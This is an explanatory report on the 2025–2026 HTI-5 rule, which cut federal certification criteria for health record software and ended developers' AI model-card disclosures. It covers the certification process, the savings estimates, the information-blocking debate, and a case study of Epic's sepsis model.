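# The Trump administration's relaxation of federal safeguards on AI healthcare tools

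## The May 2026 report and how the government certifies medical-record software

Most clinicians in the United States use electronic health record (EHR) software to read and write patients' records and to order drugs and tests. The federal government certifies this software through a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). ONC writes the requirements, outside laboratories test products against them, and Medicare gives hospitals and doctors a reason to buy only products that pass. Since January 2025, developers that build predictive artificial intelligence tools into certified software have had to tell users how they made and tested those tools. Under President Trump and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ONC set out to shorten the list of requirements through a rule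 called HTI-5, which it proposed in December 2025 and made final in October 2026.

On 13 May 2026, the nonprofit newsroom KFF Health News published Darius Tahir's article *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools*. Public comment on the proposal had closed in February, and ONC declined to discuss it with Tahir while the rule was pending. The article mainly reported that the proposal would drop requirements for developers to test their record software with doctors and nurses and to be open about the AI that advises clinicians. The main critic it quoted was Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at MedStar Health, a Maryland hospital system. Ratwani feared that the proposal would make records harder to understand and use, and that a confusing record could lead a clinician to make a mistake. Separately, he said that "there is currently no safeguard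 in place" at the federal level to vet AI scribes, which listen to a patient's visit and draft the clinical note.

The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, ended the AI disclosure duty but kept a baseline for usability, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). It cut 14 of the programme's 60 requirements, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed to cut.

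Tahir cited supporters of the proposal, including Tim Hwang, general counsel of the scribe company Abridge, who called it a "necessary modernization". Ryan Howells of Leavitt Partners, a firm that consults for digital health companies, said the old rules put too much burden on record systems and called federal regulation the biggest single obstacle to clinical innovation. Both have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the industry was divided. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, which develops EHRs, said members of the developers' trade group disagreed more about the AI disclosures than they usually do about any issue, and that the group still wanted companies to be open about the data their AI relies on. The American Hospital Association, whose members buy the software, wanted to keep the disclosures. Burchell also doubted that the proposal would end user testing. She thought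 developers would still have to do the tests but would stop reporting the results.

The Connecticut Hospital Association included Tahir's article in its news clips the same day, and POZ, a magazine for people living with HIV, republished it on 18 May. The American Organization for Nursing Leadership misstated the rules in its one-paragraph version, *AHA, clinicians worry about administration plans to relax AI safeguards*, which reported that the administration wants to eliminate regulations "requiring new artificial intelligence products to be tested on actual users". No such regulation existed. The user-testing requirement applies to functions of the record software, such as the screen on which a doctor orders a drug, whether or not they use AI.

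If Ratwani is right that no federal safeguard covers AI scribes, the proposal could not remove one. Readers could easily miss this because the article opens with a scribe. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, told Tahir that he and his colleagues end up correcting the notes that Abridge's software writes. Ratwani complained both that the government was about to loosen its rules on record software and that it had never written any for scribes, which are spreading fast and feed text into the record. The two problems need different remedies, and which one applies to a given tool depends on what certification covers.

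### How a product gets its certificate, and how it can lose it

The programme is built on certification criteria, which are numbered requirements in federal regulations. Before HTI-5 there were 60, and they covered widely different subjects. The table of contents of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), includes criteria for recording a patient's family history, listing implanted devices, reporting to cancer registries and the developer's own quality management. ONC writes the criteria through ordinary rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. A new administration can therefore reshape the programme without a vote in Congress, within the limits of the statutes that created it.

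A developer takes its product to an authorised testing laboratory rather than to ONC itself and, once the product has passed, to an authorised certification body (ONC, 2017). Both kinds of organisation need two approvals. According to *ONC Certification Explained* by Drummond Group, a company that does this work, an accreditor first confirms that the organisation is competent, and ONC then decides whether to authorise it. A programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, accredits the laboratories.

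The laboratory's checks depend on the criterion. Another Drummond page, *Don't Trust Your Critical ONC Certification Compliance to Just Anyone*, lists three kinds. Staff run ONC's prescribed test procedures, watch the developer demonstrate the software live and, for some requirements, verify the developer's statement that it complies. Developers can have a failed product retested. SLI Compliance, another authorised firm, gives them one free day of retesting and charges for any further days. Its laboratory then writes a test report and sends it to the firm's certification arm, which decides whether to issue the certificate. Hospitals can look up certified products on a public register, the Certified Health IT Product List.

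The developer pays the laboratory that tests its software, and the laboratory and the certification body may belong to the same company. ONC has long allowed this. Its *Certification Bodies & Testing Laboratories*, an archived page from the programme's early years, permits one organisation to hold both roles if it keeps "a strong firewall" between them, and requires certification bodies to renew their status every three years. Such arrangements are common in product certification and don't show that the tests are lax, but they do mean that much depends on what happens after certification, when hospitals use the software with real patients' data.

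Both the certification bodies and ONC oversee products after certification. According to ONC's *Certification of Health IT*, certification bodies must monitor the products they have certified. ONC expects some of this surveillance to take place in the field, where clinicians are using the software. An October 2016 rule on "enhanced oversight and accountability" let ONC review certified products directly. Under ONC's *Certification Program Regulations*, it can require a developer to correct a product that no longer conforms, and it can suspend or terminate the certificate. ONC's *Health IT Certification Program Overview* explains that the 2016 rule also made more of the certification bodies' surveillance results public.

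Developers also have continuing duties, which the regulations call conditions and maintenance of certification. These include testing products in real-world use and making periodic attestations. HTI-1, the December 2023 rule that created the AI disclosures, added another duty to accompany them. From January 2025, developers whose software was certified for decision support had to keep reviewing whether they still met the terms of that certification.

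### Why a voluntary programme binds

No law obliges a software company to seek certification, and ONC describes the programme as voluntary in the final rule. But the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the two big public insurance schemes, requires hospitals and clinicians to use certified software under its Promoting Interoperability programmes. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that do not meet the requirements, so a company selling an uncertified record system will struggle to find a hospital that can afford to buy it. ONC notes that other programmes, inside and outside government, have since adopted the same condition.

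More than 96% of hospitals but only 78% of office-based physicians were using certified software around the time of HTI-1, according to Ouellette in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Those figures are a few years old, but the Medicare requirement that produced them still stands.

The market for hospital records is also concentrated. Tahir cites a 2022 study in which two vendors, Epic and Oracle Health, held more than 70% of it. This makes it easier to protect patients through certification, because a requirement that changes those two companies' products changes most of what hospitals use. Howells and the administration argue that certification costs keep smaller competitors out, and that fewer requirements would give doctors more systems to choose from. The market share alone doesn't show whether they are right. Compliance costs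 could produce this concentration by deterring new entrants, but so could a preference among hospitals for large, established suppliers of a system that is expensive to replace.

The HITECH Act of 2009, part of that year's economic stimulus, paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic record systems and gave the national coordinator the authority to certify them. ONC set up a temporary certification programme in June 2010 so that certified products would be on the market when the incentive payments began in 2011, and the permanent programme was fully running by 4 October 2012, according to an archived ONC page. Successive editions of the criteria followed, and under President Obama HHS began encouraging developers to test their designs on doctors and nurses. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 shifted the emphasis towards the exchange of data. ONC's main rule under that act, issued in May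 2020, called on the industry to adopt standard software interfaces through which patients could get their own records. It also put into effect the act's provisions against "information blocking", or obstructing the exchange of health data. The next rule was HTI-1, which has "algorithm transparency" in its title and which ONC's *HTI-1 Overview Fact Sheet* (2023) also presents as a way of carrying out the Cures Act. It replaced a criterion on clinical decision support, such as alerts and reminders, that ONC had not substantially revised since 2012. From 1 January 2025 only the new criterion, with its AI disclosures, counted towards the basic set of functions that ONC expects of an EHR. Most of HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report on the rule by GAO, the congressional auditor. By then the AI disclosures will have been in force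 for about two years.

### What a certificate leaves out

ONC certifies what it calls modules, which can be any component or combination of components that meets at least one criterion. A certificate records that the module met the criteria for which the developer submitted it, not that the whole system works well for the people who use it. Ratwani's favourite example is a doctor who wants to order Tylenol and faces 30 versions of it, at different doses and for different purposes. Given how many hospitals use certified software, many of the doctors who face such lists are presumably using certified products.

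The gap is wider with AI, and ONC left it on purpose. Under HTI-1, developers were to give users enough information to judge whether a predictive tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, but the rule set no threshold for any of the five. A developer could in principle have obtained certification for software containing a mediocre predictor of, say, which patients will deteriorate overnight, provided that it disclosed how well the predictor performed in the required form and followed the rule's procedures for managing risk. The safeguard depended on someone at the hospital reading the disclosure and acting on it, and Ouellette points out that nothing obliged clinicians to read it.

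The disclosure duty was also limited to predictive tools "supplied as part of certified health IT", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Suppose a hospital uses three programs to predict which patients will deteriorate. The first came with its certified record system, the hospital's own data scientists built the second, and the hospital bought the third from a start-up and connected it to the record. HTI-1 required the company that sold the record system to document the first program but required nothing for the other two, though a nurse may see warnings from all three on the same screen.

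AI scribes fall even further outside the certification rules. HTI-1 covered technology that supports decisions by learning from data and producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, and a draft clinical note does not fit any of those terms well. The American Hospital Association, in its comments to ONC, described the disclosures as informing users about "a predictive or generative AI application", so a note-writing tool that a record company built into its own certified product might have been a borderline case. A scribe that a hospital buys from a separate company, as Kaiser Permanente did from Abridge, was clearly outside the rule. Even if the hospital's record system held every certificate that ONC offers, no laboratory in the programme would have checked whether the scribe's notes were accurate.

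## From the December 2025 proposal to the October 2026 final rule

HHS (2025) announced the proposal in a press release on 22 December 2025. The headline listed three aims: streamlining certification, protecting patients from information blocking and fostering an "Artificial Intelligence-enabled Future". The full text appeared on 29 December in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, and ONC accepted comments until 27 February 2026. Covington noted that ONC also withdrew proposals left over from HTI-2, an earlier rule in the same series.

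ONC then spent almost eight months reviewing the comments. It released the final text on 26 October 2026, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, wrote that ONC had kept most of its main aims but that the final rule fell well short of the overhaul it first proposed.

### Effective dates and early relief

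ONC set the main effective date at 60 days after the rule's publication on 28 October. That day is a Sunday, and GAO gives the date as Monday 28 December 2026. Three of the rule's numbered instructions for amending the federal code take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the 21 criteria that ONC removed or revised, 13 change on the main date, seven on 1 January 2027 and one on 1 January 2030, according to Gayed's investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026). The 2030 change is probably to the criterion for sending a patient's summary to the next provider, because Pennic reports that ONC gave the older document format for those summaries several more years. The AI disclosure duty ends on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

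Developers got some relief before the rule was final. HTI-1 had required them to finish a set of software updates by the end of 2025. ONC's list of deadlines includes new standards for reporting cases of disease to public health agencies, for producing patient summaries and for the interface that apps use to fetch patients' data. ONC then announced enforcement discretion, meaning that it kept the requirement but chose not to act on certain breaches. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, ONC declined to use its direct review power against developers whose only violation was missing HTI-1's compliance date of 1 January 2026.

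That relief did not cover the AI disclosures, which had counted towards certification since 1 January 2025. Developers had to give users these disclosures throughout 2026, while knowing that ONC planned to abolish them. Few developers probably spent much on improving them that year. Enforcement discretion is also weaker relief than repeal, because an agency can withdraw it without a new rulemaking.

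In the proposal, ONC referred to "artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled" ways of exchanging health data. The same sentence in the final rule says "super intelligence (SI)-enabled". ONC changed the term because of an executive order, not because it had a higher opinion of the technology. President Trump signed the order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026, and it left existing legal definitions unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). It tells agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to the FDA (2026). The new term could mislead readers, because researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability, while HTI-5 uses it for any AI.

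### What ONC proposed and what it finally cut

According to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* (2026), the proposal would have changed nearly 70% of the certification programme. The final rule changes 35%.

| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left as they were | 19 | 39 |
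| Privacy and security criteria | Remove all 13 | Keep all 13 |
| AI disclosures by developers | End | End |
| Information-blocking rules | Revise definitions and exceptions | Put off |
| Estimated savings | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

These counts are a poor guide to how much protection patients lost or kept. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the old criterion for clinical decision support among the 34 removals, but HTI-1 had already replaced that criterion and given it an expiry date, so removing it changed nothing. The end of the AI disclosures, the change that drew the most attention, is not among the 14 removals. It counts as one of seven revisions because ONC removed only parts of the newer decision-support criterion.

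The seven revisions in the final rule are also not the same seven that ONC proposed. ONC had proposed revising the criterion for patient demographics, but the final rule's table of contents no longer lists it.

Other changes are not included in the count because they affect developers' continuing duties rather than the criteria. Developers previously had to write a plan each year for testing their certified products in real use and then report the results. Gayed reports that they no longer have to write the plans and now report results only for certain data interfaces, including those doctors use to seek an insurer's approval for treatment. Hospitals will find less public information about how certified products perform at other hospitals.

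### Why the privacy and security criteria survived

The 13 privacy and security criteria account for most of the difference between the 34 removals proposed and the 14 in the final rule. They require health record software to have functions such as checking a user's identity, logging out idle users, encrypting data and recording who opened which chart.

ONC argued for dropping the criteria on the grounds that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds hospitals and doctors whatever software they use. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, ONC also thought the criteria had grown complex and costly for developers and their customers, and had given users a "false sense of security" that a certified record system made them compliant with HIPAA. That last concern has some merit, since a hospital can buy software that keeps perfect access logs and never look at them.

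But the criteria ensure that hospitals can buy software capable of carrying out the duties HIPAA puts on them. According to Gayed, most commenters opposed the removal, and healthcare providers warned that they would have to check for each function themselves and that developers might drop some functions to save money. Small and rural providers worried most, since they have the least power to get these functions written into a contract. An ONC official said the agency had received many comments in favour of keeping the criteria.

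Gayed sees a principle in the outcome, which is that security functions buyers cannot easily check stay under federal rules, while each vendor's account of its own AI is left to the market and other regulators. But a small hospital cannot easily check how a vendor trained a predictive model either, and it has no more bargaining power when it asks for that information than when it asks for encryption. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters also opposed ending the AI disclosures, so public opposition does not explain why ONC treated the two sets of requirements differently. ONC said it ended the disclosures because it had not seen benefits that justified their cost. The difference therefore reflects ONC's judgment of each set's value, and the case for ending the disclosures has to rest on evidence about whether anyone used them.

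### Information blocking, put off

The Cures Act's ban on information blocking applies to software developers, healthcare providers and the organisations that pass records between them. ONC's regulations set out exceptions, under which a refusal or delay does not count as information blocking. ONC proposed narrowing several of these exceptions, citing "reported misuse and abuse".

One target was the "manner" exception, which deals with the technical form and the terms on which a company hands over data. ONC was concerned that some companies were citing it to persuade people requesting data that it covered agreements and terms to which it had never applied. ONC also proposed changes to the "infeasibility" exception, which excuses a company that cannot reasonably meet a request. One condition at issue concerns outside parties that want to modify the data in a record as well as read it. ONC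 would also have deleted an exception tied to TEFCA, a national agreement for exchanging records, because it thought this exception was unnecessary and possibly harmful to others in the health data system.

None of this is in the final rule. ONC delayed its decisions on information blocking, as Vaidya reported, and the existing exceptions remain in force. The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade group, had objected to the changes and thanked ONC for taking time to consider them further.

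The harm from the delay depends on how common information blocking is, and the evidence is mixed. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reported ONC findings from July that fewer of the organisations that pass records between providers said they had run into the practice. But ONC thought that some of the companies still doing it might be doing it often, and the decline does little for hospitals that those companies supply.

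ONC is still discussing data access. Michael Lipinski, the official named as the contact in both versions of HTI-5, spoke about patients' control of their own data in Federal News Network's *Agencies continue making decisions that will shape how federal programs operate* (30 November 2026). The outlet filed the interview under both HTI-5 and HTI-6, so a successor rule is evidently under discussion.

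### The case for deregulation

ONC cites two executive orders in support of the rule. Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", which Trump issued on 31 January 2025, makes it policy to significantly reduce what private parties spend to comply with federal rules. Executive Order 14267, "Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers", followed in April 2025 and concerns rules that protect established companies from competition. Savings alone can justify removing a requirement under the first order, but justifying it under the second takes some reason to think the removal will let competitors in.

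ONC has a fairly concrete case that the proposal would reduce compliance work. Its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the proposal would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each, roughly the annual work of two full-time employees. Gayed quotes Kennedy as saying that doctors and patients "need better technology, not more Washington paperwork". The national coordinator, Tom Keane, said that certification should set a floor for healthcare "without becoming the ceiling".

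ONC also has a technical reason for removing old criteria. Many of them date from when few hospitals had electronic records, and they require specific functions, such as a way to record family history. ONC would rather focus on FHIR, a standard that breaks a record into small pieces (a patient, a lab result, a prescription) that other software can request over the web. It wants future requirements to let outside programs act on the record as well as read it, and it expects AI systems to use these connections. HTI-5 is therefore partly preparation for new rules, and ONC's summary page, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, describes it as a reset on which to build them.

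The claim about competition is harder to support. In the proposal, ONC wrote that providers "may" have more choice through competition that "may come" from lower barriers to entry. In the final rule, it wrote more confidently that this competition "will come" and that providers "will have more choices", even though it had cut the number of removals by more than half.

Certification imposes fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. Ryan Howells of Leavitt Partners made a similar argument for the proposal, which the scribe company Abridge also supported. Judging by ONC's own figures, however, certification does not seem to keep most companies out of hospitals. If 1.4 million hours works out at 4,000 hours per developer, about 350 developers already take part in the programme. Yet in the 2022 study that KFF Health News cited, two of them, Epic and Oracle Health, held more than 70% of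 the hospital market. Many of the others sell to doctors' offices or certify a single module, and the figure of 350 leaves out companies that the cost deterred from applying. Still, hundreds of companies have certified products, and very few sell record systems to many hospitals. The expense and risk of replacing a hospital's whole record system, which HTI-5 does not address, seem a likelier explanation.

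The repeal of the AI disclosures may help record vendors more than the start-ups that compete with them. A start-up that sold a separate, uncertified tool never had to make the disclosures, so it gains nothing directly, while the record vendor it competes with is relieved of a cost. According to Gayed, ONC said that the requirements fell on a relatively limited group of developers. A small record company that builds its own predictive tools would benefit, but so would Epic and Oracle. Gayed's newsletter, which welcomes the rule, names Oracle as the one stock for readers to consider as a result. He mentions that Oracle's new AI-based record system was certified in 2025, when all 60 criteria were still in place.

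The information-blocking changes seemed more likely to help newcomers. ONC wrote in the proposal that they would help providers use "innovative third-party software" with their record systems and would promote competition. Such software includes AI scribes made by companies other than the record vendor. The terms for connecting to Epic's records probably matter more to these companies than the number of criteria Epic has to meet. ONC has postponed the information-blocking changes, a decision that satisfied the EHR Association, whose members sell record systems.

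The EHR Association's response to the final rule was favourable but guarded. Leigh Burchell, its chair, said that the group was still evaluating the text but was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations. She expected several of the changes to help both developers and the providers who use their software. She was also glad that ONC had left out some proposals that had concerned the group. Developers seem to have had mixed interests in loosening the rules, because they had already paid to meet the old requirements and a familiar rule can be cheaper to follow than one that has just changed.

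### What the savings estimate counts

HHS puts the value of the final rule at $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of $108.1 million in net savings a year, starting in 2027 and continuing for ever, at a discount rate of 7%. The discount rate expresses the idea that a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar saved now. For a constant sum that never stops, the present value is the yearly amount divided by the rate:

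$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 = $1.544 billion

That is within half a per cent of the official figure, and rounding could explain nearly all of the difference. The arithmetic holds, but the assumption that the savings never end matters more. Only about $760 million of the total, roughly half, comes from the first ten years, 2027 to 2036. ONC has issued a major certification rule roughly every three years since 2020, and the AI disclosures will have lasted about two years. If a future administration restored the old requirements after five years, the savings up to then would be worth about $443 million. ONC could fairly reply that a repealed requirement does not always return, and that the costs of each new rule should be counted against that rule. But the savings reach $1.55 billion only if no one reverses the decision.

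The estimated savings rose slightly between the proposal and the final rule, even though ONC spared 20 of the 34 criteria it had proposed to remove. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) reported that the proposal would save $1.53 billion in total, including $650 million over the first five years. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable. The proposal's five-year figure averages $130 million a year, more than the $108.1 million in the final rule, so ONC probably changed its method or its inputs. But if the estimates are roughly comparable, the spared criteria cost developers very little. This would weaken the argument that the privacy and security criteria had become too expensive, and it would mean that most of the savings came from elsewhere in the rule.

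The larger omission is what hospitals will spend to obtain by contract, or find out for themselves, what developers used to have to tell them. The $108.1 million covers only developers' compliance and testing work, and ONC projects no new continuing compliance costs for developers. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the old disclosure items into their purchase agreements and to monitor predictive tools on their own, and both take staff time. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so the yearly saving comes to roughly $18,000 for each. A hospital could easily spend that much on a specialist's time to check a handful of AI tools. Many hospitals won't do the extra work, which raises the risk that nobody notices a bad tool. The estimate leaves out that risk, which is hard to value in dollars, and so effectively treats it as zero.

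GAO reviewed the rule for Congress in a report dated 16 November 2026, as the law requires for every major rule. A rule is generally major if it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, and HTI-5 is just over that threshold at $108.1 million. GAO's task was to report whether HHS had followed the required procedure, including preparing a cost-benefit analysis, and not to judge whether the savings were real or whether hospitals would be worse off without the disclosures. In its letter, GAO attributes to HHS the claims that the rule reduces burden and supports innovation. The summary at the top of GAO's page could be mistaken for an endorsement because it states that GAO "found" these things.

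## AI model cards: what developers had to disclose and why the requirement was removed

ONC set modest requirements for decision support in 2012. Certified record systems had to offer clinicians alerts and similar advice and show the source, such as a citation to a guideline. By 2023, according to ONC, the spread of software that learns from data had made new requirements necessary. ONC (2024) published them in HTI-1 on 9 January 2024 as the "decision support interventions" criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11).

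### Rule-based and predictive advice

A rule-based alert applies rules that people wrote. For example, it might warn a doctor who orders a certain diabetes drug for a patient whose last kidney test fell below a set level. HTI-1 calls this "evidence-based" support and required developers to disclose 13 short facts about it, including the study or guideline behind the alert, who developed and funded it, and whether it uses any of nine kinds of patient data, such as race, sex or date of birth.

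Under HTI-1's definition, predictive decision support relies on models that "derive relationships from training data". The software finds a pattern in past patients' records and applies it to new ones, rather than following a rule someone wrote. The definition applies regardless of a model's complexity, so it includes a short formula fitted to a few thousand charts but not an elaborate flowchart written by specialists. It also doesn't mention diagnosis or treatment, so it could cover a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment.

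ONC asked for more information about predictive tools because they are harder to judge by reading them. A pharmacist can read the kidney rule and disagree with it, but can learn little from reading a fitted formula about whether it will work on a particular ward. To judge that, the pharmacist needs to know which patients the formula was fitted to and how it performed in tests. The 31 source attributes for predictive tools, which together make up the model card, mostly concern those two things.

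| Group | Items | What the card had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The developer's name and contact details, the source of funding, what the tool produces and what type of output that is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses the developer warns against, and known risks and limits |
| Training data | 4 | Which patients the developer included, whether race, sex and similar facts are inputs, how representative the patients were, and how relevant the data are to the intended setting |
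| Fairness | 2 | The developer's approach to making the output fair and reducing bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, where, how and on which patients |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on data from the original source and on outside data, and any studies of effects on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How and how often someone checks accuracy and fairness over time, and the results on local data |
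| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Of HTI-1's disclosure requirements, the one about who funded a tool's development is perhaps the least obvious. Nonalgorithmic defends it with the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. The comparison is loose because the disclosure requirement did not cover tools outside certified record software. Disclosing who funded a tool's development also would not necessarily have revealed how the vendor profits from the tool's decisions.

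### Who filled in the card and who could see it

The company that sold the certified record system had to complete the card, in plain language, for every predictive tool it supplied as part of that system, including tools licensed from other firms. If a hospital built a tool itself or bought one separately, the company only had to provide fields where the hospital could enter the same information. The hospital and its other supplier could decide whether to fill them in.

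ONC's 2023 proposal for HTI-1 would also have covered tools that merely connected to certified software, and would have required the record system to show when another party's information was missing. ONC dropped both provisions. In Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, the agency confirms that it had "not finalized proposed requirements" to flag the missing information. A hospital that found an empty card for a start-up's tool therefore could not tell whether the start-up had refused to answer or had never been asked.

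Even the record company did not have to fill in every item on its own card. If it had no external validation, no results on outside or local data, or no update schedule, it could comply with the rule by marking those items as unavailable. This was a sensible concession to new tools, which have no track record, but it meant a card could lack the evidence a buyer would most want.

The cards were also not public. HTI-1 required access for "a limited set of identified users", which in practice meant staff chosen by the hospital. *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026), from AMIA, a society of more than 6,000 health information specialists, argued that cards could help patients understand the AI used in their care and ask informed questions about it. But HTI-1 did not give patients access, so they would have depended on the hospital to pass the information on.

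A companion duty, called intervention risk management, applied to the same tools. The record company had to analyse each tool for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and take steps to reduce the risks it found. It also had to set policies for how it acquired, managed and used data, and publish a summary of these practices online. The summary was the only part of the scheme that outsiders could read, and it covered the company's practices, such as testing models for bias, but not the results.

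### A sepsis alert's card, field by field

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment works best when it starts early, so hospitals want software that warns them of sepsis. Epic, one of the two dominant health record vendors, has long supplied a sepsis model with its system. Researchers have examined that model closely enough to show what a buyer could and could not have learned from a model card.

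Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. No federal model card existed because HTI-1 was still years away, but suppose Michigan had received one before switching the model on.

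The fields for output and purpose would have named Epic as the developer and described a score, recalculated every 15 minutes, that prompts staff to look more closely at a hospital patient who may be developing sepsis. Under training data, the hospital would have read that Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The sample was large, but it came from only three systems, so a careful reader would have asked whether their patients and care practices resembled Michigan's.

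The same group of fields would have shown whether the model used race, sex, age and similar facts as inputs. HTI-1 did not require the card to list clinical inputs, so a compliant card could have left out an important one: whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which Epic's model took into account. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders may alert them after they have recognized the infection themselves.

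Epic's own documents reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan the figure was 0.63. This measure of performance is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

At the alert threshold that the Michigan team used, which lay within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model caught 843 of these and missed 1,709, which is two thirds. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis:

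843 ÷ 6,971 = 0.12

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one real case. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the 843. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about 7% of all sepsis patients. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, which Epic said customers should do before using it.

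A model card with only Epic's figures would have reassured Michigan. The warning would have been the empty fields for external validation, because no independent team had yet published a test of the model. Recognizing an empty field as a reason for caution takes training, and testing the model against the hospital's own records, as the Michigan team did next, takes more expertise. The monitoring fields were for results on local data, which a hospital about to install a tool would not yet have had.

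Epic has since changed the model. Casey Ross reported in the health news outlet STAT in October 2022 that the company now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. The 2021 figures therefore come from an old version and don't measure how well the current one performs.

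Both sides of the argument over HTI-5 can cite this history. Epic improved its model without any federal disclosure rule, after outside researchers published an embarrassing result. But those researchers worked at a large university hospital with its own data scientists, and hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when the study came out. A small hospital can't repeat that study, and a model card that marked external validation as unavailable might have been its only hint of a problem.

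### Whether anyone read the cards

ONC's main reason for ending the requirement was that the cards went unread. In its proposal, quoted by the California Department of Justice (2026), ONC wrote that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the information. It said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, filled in or changed one source attribute. It had also found no research showing that the requirement had improved how healthcare organisations evaluate and use AI.

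These statements are about missing evidence, which would have been surprising to find. Outsiders could not see who opened the cards inside hospitals' own systems, and HTI-1 did not require anyone to count how often they were opened. AMIA pointed out that developers had until 31 December 2024 to update their software, which left only 2025 to judge the results, and ONC published its proposal before that year was over. A study of how hospitals used the cards would barely have had time to collect data, let alone appear in a journal. AMIA asked ONC what literature review or other method it had used to reach its conclusion, and how it had monitored the requirement.

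Before proposing to end the rule, ONC could have asked a few large developers how often users opened the model cards, since record systems can log which screens users open. The lack of published research is weak evidence that nobody used the cards, but it does mean that the benefits ONC forecast in 2023 remain unproven.

The opponents' evidence has a weakness too, because most of it shows people wanting information rather than using it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking hospitals about their decision-making software in August 2022. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, because the vendors treated the details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. These answers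 are a good argument for a disclosure rule. But the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, and the California Department of Justice does not say how many answers came after that date, so the inquiry can't show whether the rule solved the problem.

Surveys have the same limitation. About 90% of more than 150 respondents to a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, rated transparency as important. They were the coalition's own members and presumably cared about the subject more than most. A survey of doctors by the American Medical Association, which AMIA cites, found that 78% would find it useful to know how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% wanted performance and validation data. Doctors can say this in a survey without ever using the information. AMIA conceded that physicians may not always look at it,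 but said they would be more likely to distrust a tool that came without it.

Hospitals' voluntary use of model cards is somewhat better evidence of demand. The coalition designed its own card and, according to the California Department of Justice, put cards into use at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. AMIA reported that health systems ask record vendors and others for model cards and similar information when they consider buying a tool. They probably wouldn't do this for documents they never read. Yet ONC's supporters could reply that the market therefore supplies cards without a mandate, at least to large buyers like Kaiser. And neither California nor AMIA named a hospital that had rejected or changed a tool because of something on a federal card, which would have been stronger evidence than any survey.

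### The argument over who the readers were

Opponents also said that ONC had the wrong readers in mind. AMIA wrote that transparency mainly serves the health-system committees that evaluate AI, which can then advise clinicians on using it. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which speaks for long-term care providers on technology, likewise asked ONC to ensure that AI model cards were available for "algorithm governance and safety". The American Hospital Association also wanted to keep the cards but otherwise supported ONC's aim of removing duplicate requirements, TechTarget reported.

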